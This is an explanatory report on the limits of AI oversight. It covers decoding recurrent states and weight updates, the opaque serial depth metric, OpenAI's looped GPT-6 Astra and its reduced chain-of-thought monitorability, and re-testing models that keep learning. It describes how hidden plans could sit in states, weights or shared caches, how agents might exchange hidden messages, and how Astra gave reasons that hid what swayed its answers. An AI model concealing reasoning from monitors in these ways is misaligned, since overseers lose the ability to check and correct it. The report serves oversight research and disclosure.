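The effect of a pattern on a later word is roughly the product of three factors: how much of the pattern the forget gates have kept, how well the layer's current query matches the pattern, and how strongly the pattern favours that word. This formula accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the effects of eight patterns. Young also replaced the model's own update with the best-matching pattern. In 92.4 percent of 4,851 cases, this disturbed the predictions less than deleting the update did. This is a weak test,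 since even a rough copy of an update can easily be better than none.

Young's main results come from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. With the same training recipe, replacing an update in the 4-billion-parameter version worked no better than chance. The dictionary also depended on its random initialization. Fewer than 1 percent of its patterns closely matched a pattern from another training run, so two overseers who trained separate dictionaries could end up describing the same state in different terms.

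### Swapping states in hybrid models

A researcher can also learn what a memory does by giving it to the model in a different context. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, did this with two hybrids of 3 and 4 billion parameters. After a model read a text, they kept only its KV cache or only its recurrent state, then asked a question.

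The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up exact items with only the cache, and none with only the state. The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to answer in. With only the state, the models followed these instructions 70 to 80 percent as often as with both memories. With only the cache, a model told "Answer only in French" could say that the requested language was French, but it replied to other questions in English.

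Some of these failures might have occurred because deleting half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, so the team also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text in the language requested by the second.

Questioning a model is an unreliable way to find out what its state contains. When models had only the state left from reading a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they often wrongly identified "sleep" as a word on the list. They also wrongly identified "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state had kept the theme and parts of the words, but no record of which words had appeared.

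The state can also determine which facts a hybrid looks up. *Who Asks, Who Answers* gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight key-value pairs and asked for one value. The researchers took the output of one block of recurrent layers from a prompt about a different key and inserted it at the last token. The model then gave the different key's value in 99 percent of cases, even though the prompt still asked for the original key's value. Transplanting the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer. In larger models, several blocks together determined which value the model retrieved, so an overseer would have to monitor more than one block.

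Given these results, a hybrid model's state could hold the aim of a hidden plan and influence what the model looks up, while the details stay in the cache. Anyone with the log can read the text from which the cache was computed. Nobody has tested whether this division occurs for anything as complex as a plan.

### Reading weight changes

There is little research so far on what the weight changes from test-time training mean. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, studied the updates in models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, whose layers each train a small memory as they process text. Hu ran two of these models on *War and Peace* in stretches of 2,048 tokens and switched off parts of the update. Removing the updates entirely raised perplexity from 12.8 to 54.2 in the smaller model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the larger. Removing only the part that depends directly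 on the memory's current prediction, which roughly corresponds to the correction in the delta rule, raised it by less than 3 percent.

The models therefore rely heavily on what they store as they read, but the experiment doesn't identify what that is. Sen Sharma and colleagues edited each fact with a simple change to one matrix. Picking out one fact from a TTT-E2E update would probably be much harder, because the update mixes many facts across several layers.

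An overseer can also ask the changed and original models the same questions, as the self-editing Qwen model did with its own copies. This requires no decoding, but it reveals only differences that show up in the answers to those questions.

### Signs of trouble in the numbers

Some problems can be detected in a state without decoding it. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the Gated DeltaNet-2 crash, they also tracked the state's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. The rank quickly fell to about one, so nearly everything in the state lay along a single direction before the numbers overflowed at token 52,736.

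Software could monitor a state's size and rank with little computation and stop a session if an unusual input destabilised the state. However, these measurements would not show what information the state contains, which could include a plan.

### From single words to plans

Most of these experiments looked for something the researchers already knew was there. Wang and Reid knew which words were on the list, and Afendulev and colleagues had written the instructions themselves. An overseer looking for a hidden plan would not know which words to check. A plan also depends on how its parts relate, such as the order of steps and the conditions for taking them, whereas the lens ranks single tokens. In a more relevant test, researchers would give a model a secret plan, have it read 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, and ask a team that had not seen the plan to reconstruct it from the state.

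The models in these studies are also far smaller than the leading hybrids. The largest pure Mamba has 2.8 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's total. As late as September 2026, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared features in models with 130 and 70 million parameters. Young's main dictionary covers one recurrent head, whose state holds 16,384 numbers, while K3 has about 6,600 heads of that size.

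Researchers can study larger hybrids if they have the weights and enough hardware. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tracked unusually large internal values in models with up to 397 billion parameters, but did not decode what the models' states contained. Moonshot has published K3's weights, so outside researchers could try the lens and the swapping experiments on a leading hybrid.

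## Opaque serial depth as a measure of hidden computation

Nobody can yet read a plan out of a recurrent state, but a developer can calculate a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that can run inside it without passing through a human-readable step. Google DeepMind proposed this measure in March 2026. The calculation needs only the model's design, so a developer can do it before paying for a training run.

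The Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a plain one.

### Counting steps in a circuit

A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Google DeepMind's definition allows gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, and gates that transform a single number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that must happen one after another.

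Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, and the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of the length of *P*)

The circuit's size can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, any network would count as shallow, because the circuit could be a huge lookup table with the answer to every possible input.

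The paper's small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

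The total depth is 9. Widening the layers adds very little depth. With eight neurons per layer instead of four, the depth would be 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds instead of two.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through any readable point. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are the tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does a long computation in total, but its opaque serial depth is that of one pass through the network, because every pass ends in a token.

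The team calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. *T* is the text length in tokens, up to about 32,000 for the smallest model and 128,000 for the others.

| Model | Bound on depth | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

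Doubling the text length adds 8 steps to the smallest model's depth and 20 to the largest's. Nearly all the depth comes from the number of layers and the computation in each.

Widely believed conjectures in complexity theory imply that circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with input size cannot solve some problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly. One such problem is planning a series of actions in which each action changes the situation for the next. If the conjectures hold, a shallow network should struggle to plan far ahead without writing down intermediate steps.

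### How depth grows with the text

The growth rates depend on the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the width *D*, which is how many numbers represent each token. O(…) notation leaves out constant factors.

A transformer with *L* layers and width *D*, processing *T* tokens, has an opaque serial depth of O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)). Each layer adds up numbers across the width, which takes about log *D* sequential steps, and attention also adds up contributions from all earlier tokens, which takes about log *T* steps.

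In a recurrent network, moving from one token to the next also takes a step of computation, because each state depends on the one before. The longest path passes through *L* layers and *T* tokens, so the depth is O((*L* + *T*) log *D*). A model can also feed its final hidden state back into its first layer in place of a written token, as Meta's experimental method COCONUT does. Each time it does this, the depth grows by a full pass through the network.

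The table compares these rates for a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, on a text of 1,048,576 tokens. The figures are useful only for rough comparison because they leave out the constants.

| Design | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,980 |
| Transformer with 1,000 unwritten thoughts | 1,000 × *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1.98 million |
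| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 13.6 million |
| Model with a persistent unreadable memory | None in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | Unbounded |

The last row describes a model that can read a memory that people can't read, process the contents and write the result back for a later session. Each stored item may then contain the result of all the processing before it. Counting every use of the model would give an upper limit on opaque serial depth, but probably one too high to reassure anyone.

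### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a more specific version called NLS depth, and a slightly extended version followed in November. Redwood has also proposed the measure as a baseline for companies' reports on their architectures.

Redwood allows any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. One such gate can replace several of Google DeepMind's, so Redwood's bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, while Google DeepMind's is 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the measure.

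The more important difference is in what counts as readable. Google DeepMind leaves this to whoever does the calculation and suggests two approaches. One is to test whether the step helps people answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to consider whether training pushed the step towards imitating human text. Redwood sets a fixed rule, under which a step is readable if it meets these conditions:

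- The model learned in its initial training to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Practically all the tokens it can produce there got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a code for some other kind of data.
- Training sends no gradients back through the tokens, since this could turn them into whatever signal is most useful to the next pass.

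A developer can check these conditions before training, but under them a chain of thought that degenerates into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Redwood accepts this because nobody can know in advance whether the text will stay legible.

For a standard transformer, the measure is roughly

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 60-layer model in the table would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. By Redwood's calculations, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If spending on computation keeps rising at its historical pace, depth would grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three to four years.

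A change of architecture can immediately have the same effect. Running all the layers twice for each token doubles the opaque serial depth, which is why the measure is part of the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Why linear recurrence adds little depth

Redwood counts a model like Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer on a long text, although the rate for recurrent networks would make it thousands of times deeper. Both definitions use the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, even if the software updates the state one token at a time. For a linear recurrence like Mamba's, the parallel scan is a shallow circuit, because two consecutive linear updates combine into one of the same form. Repeatedly merging updates in pairs covers 1,048,576 tokens in 20 rounds.

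The number of steps in each round depends on the matrix that updates the state. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so a merge needs one multiplication and one addition, and the 20 rounds add about 40 steps to a layer. DeltaNet's matrices mix the numbers in the state. With a state of 128 × 128 numbers, as in Kimi K3, each merge is a full matrix multiplication, which takes one step to multiply and seven to add. The 20 rounds then add about 160 steps, still far fewer than a million.

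A nonlinear recurrence has no such shortcut. Two tanh steps can't be combined into one, so each merge makes the expression longer without reducing the circuit's depth.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that this difference is fundamental, given standard conjectures. A circuit can compute any linear recurrence at a depth that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the text's length. For some nonlinear recurrences with high-precision states, no fixed power of the logarithm is enough.

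Nonlinear networks with very small states are an exception. If the state has only about as many bits as the logarithm of the text's length, the depth needs to grow only with the square of that logarithm, or about 400 instead of 20 at a million tokens. A circuit can achieve this by processing every possible state in parallel. But a state of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, more than the number of gates Redwood allows, and working models have states of many thousands of bits or more.

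Redwood finds that Kimi K3, with its DeltaNet-type layers, has considerably more depth per layer than a standard transformer. Redwood considers K3 "somewhat concerning" for oversight, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. This seems reasonable, because the extra steps in a scan only multiply and add matrices, whereas an additional layer could apply a new learned operation to the previous layer's output.

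### Tests of hidden reasoning

A linear recurrence with moderate depth may still be able to keep track of more than a few hidden steps. In a toy experiment, a researcher trained a four-layer transformer and a four-layer Mamba to do two calculations on a list of words such as "two" and "double". In the visible calculation, the model added up the number of letters in the words, modulo 5, and wrote down each running total. In the hidden calculation, it applied each word as an operation to a second number, also modulo 5, and could write down only the final result. The order of the words matters in the hidden calculation, since doubling 2 and then adding two gives 1, while adding two and then doubling gives 3.

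The transformer solved longer hidden tasks than Mamba, though the researcher had expected Mamba to do better because of its recurrence. Mamba updates each number in its state separately. If one number stands for "the value is 2" and another for "the value is 4", the word "double" should turn the first off and the second on. But the update of the second number can't depend on whether the first was on. When the researcher changed the recurrence so that the numbers could influence each other, Mamba solved the hidden task. The change also added a nonlinear function, and Mamba did slightly better without it.

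The transformers didn't make full use of their layers either. In theory, each extra layer should allow one more hidden step, but the models needed about three extra layers per step. These were tiny models trained on about a million examples, and longer training would probably narrow the gap.

Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern on harder tasks. They trained models on problems of up to 100 items and tested them on up to 300. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and a nonlinear recurrent network all learned to multiply a long series of 3 × 3 matrices and stayed fairly accurate on longer series. Mamba and the transformer did much worse. In the second task, the models had to follow links through a list and decide whether they led from one point to another. All the models did well at the lengths they had trained on, but only the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect on longer lists.

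Depth is an incomplete guide to what a model can do without writing out its steps. Mamba has a somewhat greater depth than a comparable transformer, yet it did worse on the toy task. A linear recurrence that mixes its numbers, as K3's recurrent layers do, can carry a hidden value through any number of simple updates, even though its depth grows only slowly with the length of the text. A long hidden plan would probably need more, because its later steps would depend on earlier results in more complicated ways.

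### Test-time training

Redwood counts test-time training as a large increase in opaque serial depth by default. Each learning step computes a gradient backwards from the model's last layer and uses it to change the weights. Information from the end of the network can thus affect earlier layers when the model processes the next stretch of text, without passing through a token. In principle, someone could choose the weights so that these updates carry everything in the last layer back to the first. Redwood thinks it is hard to rule out in advance that a particular method does something similar.

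How much this adds depends on which weights change and how often. TTT-E2E, which takes a learning step about every 1,000 tokens, updates weights only in the last eight of its 32 blocks. A chain of computation can run up through these eight blocks, back down through them to compute the gradient, and up again with the new weights. Over 128 updates, this chain passes through about 128 × 16 = 2,048 blocks, or 64 times as many as a single pass, assuming the backward computation is about as deep as the forward one. By comparison, a model that reasoned in 1,000 unwritten thoughts would reach 1,000 times the depth of a single pass, and its thoughts could start again from the first layer.

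Redwood is more worried when training makes the weight updates useful. In dynamic evaluation, the model hasn't been trained to use its weight changes as messages to itself, so Redwood would consider a definition that excluded this method. But TTT-E2E's outer training loop rewards updates that help with later text, so it would reinforce carrying unwritten reasoning forward in the weights if that helped.

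The outer loop also sends gradients through many consecutive updates, which breaks Redwood's rule for readable steps. Redwood compares a scaled-up version to a model that has full unreadable recurrence but can use it only occasionally.

There is no evidence that TTT-E2E reasons in this way, and its failure on the passkey test suggests that its updates preserve specific details poorly. The calculated depth shows how much hidden serial computation the design allows, and a model trained for harder tasks might come closer to that limit.

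Some test-time-training layers have much less room for hidden serial computation. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of layers that learn to return values for keys can be rewritten as linear attention and computed fully in parallel. Opaque serial depth is measured on the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so these layers should add a moderate amount, as DeltaNet does. The result doesn't cover TTT-E2E, which learns from errors in the network's final predictions.

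### Learning between sessions

Redwood doesn't count training between sessions toward opaque serial depth. Otherwise every model would have an enormous depth, because ordinary training is a long chain of gradient steps. Redwood treats this training as something the developer does to the model, separate from the model's own reasoning. It also makes an exception for a model that changes weights by writing code, because people can read the code. This exception would cover the Qwen model that edited its own weights with short programs.

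The exclusion is reasonable for Cursor's training of Composer, because each update pooled data from so many users that a single session was unlikely to pass hidden information to the next.

It works less well for a model that learns separately for each user. Suppose an assistant works on one project for a year, and the software trains it every night on that day's session. Its weights go through 365 rounds of learning, each built on the last. If the software instead saved the assistant's internal activations each night and reloaded them the next morning, Redwood would count the whole chain, because it treats stored activations as an unreadable memory. Google DeepMind's analysis would set no limit on the depth for either weights or activations if the assistant could use the memory for further processing. Weights and activations can carry the same information, so the two setups shouldn't get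 very different scores.

TTT-E2E's changed weights would be even harder to classify if they were kept after a session. The updates happen while the model runs, so they count towards the depth of that session. In the next session, the saved weights could count either as an unreadable memory or as the result of earlier training.

One argument for the exclusion is that slow loops are less dangerous than fast ones. Redwood considers an alternative definition that would ignore unreadable loops if they ran only about once a day or once a week. With loops that slow, an overseer could test the assistant between rounds, and the assistant would still have to write out any long reasoning within each session. But a slow loop is enough for a plan that develops over months. For models that keep learning, a developer could report the number of updates since the last thorough test alongside depth.

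### Where the number misleads

Published depths are upper bounds, since finding the shallowest possible circuit is impractical. Google DeepMind's automatic calculator gives Gemma 3 models about 28 percent more depth than calculations by hand, because it misses some shortcuts, and such differences can affect comparisons. The March paper suggested that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, which use their whole network for every token. Its example had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also had only 28 layers, while the Gemma model had 48. In the newer Gemma 4 family, the calculator gives a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and only 13,750 for the larger dense one.

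The choice of which steps count as readable can matter far more. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, fills a block of text with random tokens and refines the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on draft tokens together with lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculate a depth of 608,016 if these intermediate results count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. The first figure is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

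The team then replaced each list with one based on only its eight most likely tokens, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. When the team ignored tokens with a very low probability, most of the remaining likely tokens were guesses at the final text. Engels and colleagues conclude that the intermediate results are largely interpretable. Redwood still counts the model as having high depth, because initial training didn't give those lists a clear human meaning, and it expects this sort of decoding to work less well in larger models.

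The two organisations also disagree about methods that feed the model a weighted mixture of possible next tokens instead of a single token. Google DeepMind's paper treats these mixtures as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens, but Redwood counts them as unreadable because they were not part of the model's initial training.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score for another reason. Each of its 61 layers performs two normalisations, and each normalisation adds 100 steps by repeating a simple calculation many times. Together they add 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 steps. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any meaningful reasoning. Redwood calls the result a flaw in its definition.

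The normalisations may not explain the whole score. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest path is only 25 percent shorter without them. It still has more than 9,000 steps, compared with about 5,400 from the formula for a standard transformer with 61 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens. Sheffield and colleagues suggest weighting each path by how much computation it involves, so that long chains of trivial operations would count for less, but they have not worked out such a measure.

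## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. This makes the model deeper without adding weights, so it can gain some of the benefit of a larger model without needing more storage. In September 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra the same week and disclosed that its chain of thought gave monitors much less useful information than earlier models' did. Nobody outside the company knows whether looping contributed to this.

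### Recurrence in depth and recurrence along the text

Researchers call both Mamba and looped transformers recurrent, but Mamba's recurrence runs from one token to the next. A looped transformer passes a result from later layers back to earlier ones while working on a single token, then discards that result and starts afresh on the next token. It reads earlier text through ordinary attention and has an ordinary context window. Looping therefore lets a model reason for longer before it writes, without letting it remember more.

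The best-known example is Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has only eight layers. The first two turn the token into a list of numbers *e*, the middle four form a block *R* that runs repeatedly, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. The loop starts from random numbers *s*₀ and computes

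*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

The block receives *e* again on every pass, so information about the token is always available to it. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops, it passes through 260. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would work with different loop counts. Its scores on reasoning tests rose when it ran more loops.

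Later models have used far fewer.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 2025 | Up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, of which 2 billion are active | 2 |

Adding parameters has usually helped more than adding loops for the same amount of computation. Using many loops can also make a model unstable. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that plain looped transformers with 318 million parameters got worse as the number of loops increased from three to six and collapsed at nine, though a modified version could train with up to 12.

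### What OpenAI has confirmed

According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, OpenAI built Astra with a method similar to Huginn's but limited its use to keep the chain of thought legible. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They too said that OpenAI had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote on X that the computational depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

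This limit allows some looping. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could run 50 layers four times and stay within the limit. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number of layers or a depth.

Fortune's account implies that Astra uses some looping, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) said in November that OpenAI had "not categorically confirmed" this. OpenAI has not disclosed how many loops Astra runs, whether the number varies, or how the loops use the cache.

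### What the system card measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In the main tests, Astra did a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

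OpenAI scored the monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it recognised by the share of negative cases it correctly cleared, so both kinds of error lowered the score. A monitor that recognised 80 percent of positive cases and cleared 90 percent of negative ones would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear no negative cases.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it had access only to the chain of thought. It also did worse on Astra when it had access to everything. It did better on Astra when it had access only to the actions, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

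Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought. Astra often wrote little or no reasoning, or left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed, especially for longer chains, but a gap remained in two sets of tests. On one set of health questions, for instance, information OpenAI had added shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning.

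Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it had a 50 percent chance of solving, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. UK AISI also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though still generally understandable.

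### Why the cause is still unknown

Astra is much better than Sol at following instructions about the form and content of its own reasoning, an ability known as chain-of-thought controllability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause this increase, and is still investigating what did. Its statement covers only controllability, not Astra's improvement over Sol at answering without reasoning in text.

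Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, gives a broader explanation for why OpenAI can rely less on chain-of-thought monitoring:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people or other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
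- Better initial training makes models more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

None of these is about architecture. But looping and better initial training would both make a model more capable without written reasoning. Their effects would look much alike, so outsiders can't use Astra's test scores to tell them apart.

In experiments with open-weight models, about 1.3 times as many layers were enough to double the time horizon without written reasoning, though confounding factors make this figure uncertain. At that rate, an increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 2.3 times as many layers, but this doesn't show that depth caused the increase. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, whereas UK AISI compared it with Sol, and an extra loop probably helps less than an extra set of layers with their own weights. Training two models that differ only in whether they loop, and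 giving both the same tests, would provide better evidence.

### Whether looping is worse than adding layers

Raschka argues that repeating layers does not in itself suppress a model's visible reasoning. Repetition adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. A looped model may need fewer reasoning tokens as a result, but so may a larger model without loops. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol may need fewer than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. On this view, a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

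A looped model might even be slightly easier to oversee. It has to use the same weights on both passes, which restricts what it can compute. Models such as Huginn and Ouro can also stop after different numbers of loops, so software can turn the result of each loop into a token. One researcher who tried this on Ouro found that every loop gave the same token more than 95 percent of the time. An overseer could concentrate on the cases where the extra loops changed the token. But many of those changes affected only the phrasing, and a series of single tokens reveals much less than a written explanation.

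The main argument for greater concern is that a developer can raise the number of loops later. Making an ordinary model deeper means training new layers, which slows down the most expensive part of training. A developer could instead train a looped model with few loops and then increase the number with little or no further training. Under competition, even a company that started with a low limit might be tempted to raise it.

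How far this could go is uncertain. Huginn still worked with 64 loops, but Fu and colleagues found that performance became unpredictable when a model ran more loops than it was trained with. The largest published looped model uses only two loops. These results come from models far smaller than Astra, so they don't show what would happen at Astra's size.

Researchers also have not agreed on a limit for hidden depth, the number of consecutive operations a model can do without writing text. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if that number was below 100,000. He estimated that GPT-3 does about 400 per token, so a looped version could repeat its layers 250 times per token before reaching the limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thought this limit was far too high.

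Raschka's comparison is convincing for two models of the same depth. But a looped model's depth depends on how many loops it is set to run as well as on its design. Developers who report depth should therefore give both the number of loops the model normally runs and the highest number at which it works well.

### Sharing a cache between loops

The comparison also assumes that looping adds the same amount of depth however long the text is. Some ways of saving memory would break this assumption.

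Each loop computes new keys and values, so a block that runs ten times needs ten times as much cache as one that runs once. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to reduce this by letting loops share cache slots. If a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots for each token's keys and values, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on.

When the model moves to the next token, its first loop reads from slot 1 what loop 6 stored for the previous token. The model builds on that result through its own sixth loop, which stores a new result in slot 1 for the following token's first loop to read. The chain of computation grows by about five loops per token, so it could be about 5,000 loops long after 1,000 tokens. If every loop had its own slot, the chain could never be longer than ten loops, because each loop would read only what the same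 loop had stored for earlier tokens.

Such a model would combine both kinds of recurrence, looping over each token and carrying unfinished reasoning from one token to the next. Because the looped layers are nonlinear, the parallel shortcut that keeps Mamba's depth low would not apply. The argument by Korbak and colleagues that long reasoning must pass through written text would no longer hold. The model would still have to write tokens to get more steps, but those tokens could be filler. It would not gain memory beyond its context window, since the shared results are in the cache.

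There is no direct evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. Pachocki's statement would rule out such sharing if "depth" meant the longest chain of computation over a whole text, but not if it meant the depth for each token.

One researcher tested for hidden reasoning of this kind by giving models long lists of simple instructions, such as "b = b − d", and asking for the final value of one variable without any written steps. A model with a shared cache could, in principle, work out each step as it read the list. Astra handled lists about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. On revised tasks that ruled out some statistical shortcuts, it still led every other model tested by a factor of about three. This is a bigger lead than one might expect from a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4. Better training could also explain it, so the result doesn't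 establish how Astra works, but it is a reason to ask OpenAI about the cache.

### Proposals for disclosure

UK AISI had warned about changes of this kind before Astra's release. Its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts and a literature review to conclude that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* notes that the experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason entirely in internal numbers would become dominant. Astra falls between the two outcomes because it still writes out reasoning but needs to do so less often.

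The report treats memory as a separate risk. Today's systems mostly store memories and exchange messages as text, but Taylor writes that future ones might store lists of numbers instead or keep updating their weights between sessions. The report recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where possible, keep logs complete enough to reproduce worrying behaviour, and forecast whether the properties behind their safety claims will last.

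A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what companies should report. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Companies would do three things:

1. **Report on architecture.** They would publish the approximate opaque serial depth of these models, ideally as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. They would also say whether agents exchange internal activations, store shared memories in that form or pass each other parts of the KV cache. Sharing a cache between agents could allow hidden communication while adding little depth.
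2. **Share evidence on monitorability.** Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.
3. **Publish a policy.** It would explain which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe to monitor, and how the company weighs monitorability against performance.

Outside evaluators could interview employees instead of seeing the architecture themselves, and employees would have a way to report false claims to them. This makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but the evaluators would depend on what employees know and are willing to say.

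Redwood Research also suggests measuring how much a new method improves a model's abilities without written reasoning, relative to its abilities overall. For Astra, this could help show what looping contributed. Pachocki's factor of two resembles the depth figure Redwood wants, but its baseline is a closed model.

Companies have accepted parts of this approach. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about an architecture if it were highly relevant to a risk assessment, though the company warns that such information could easily leak. Google DeepMind may give evaluators raw chains of thought when a specific safety question justifies it. Both companies are describing private access for evaluators, whereas Redwood also wants regular public reports.

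Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for companies to disclose, starting with outside access to raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They find that none of the three leading American developers covers all five, although at least one has reported on each indicator.

OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway, so publicity alone may not preserve monitorability.

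## Safety tests and legal rules for models whose weights keep changing

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it refuses harmful requests, which dangerous tasks it can do and how it behaves as an agent. The results describe the tested weights, so they remain a reasonable guide as long as those weights stay fixed. A model that learns in use soon has different weights, so the developer has to test it again or show that the old results still apply.

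### One tested model and 100,000 copies

Suppose a company tests one assistant and then gives each of 100,000 users a private copy that learns every night from that day's work. After 30 nights, the company has produced three million new sets of weights without testing any of them.

Suppose also that ten copies have begun to help with requests they should refuse. If the company tests 300 copies at random, it has about a 3 percent chance of including any of the ten. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to test about 26,000 copies. At 330 test requests per copy, it would have 8.6 million answers to grade. All the copies would have changed again by the next morning.

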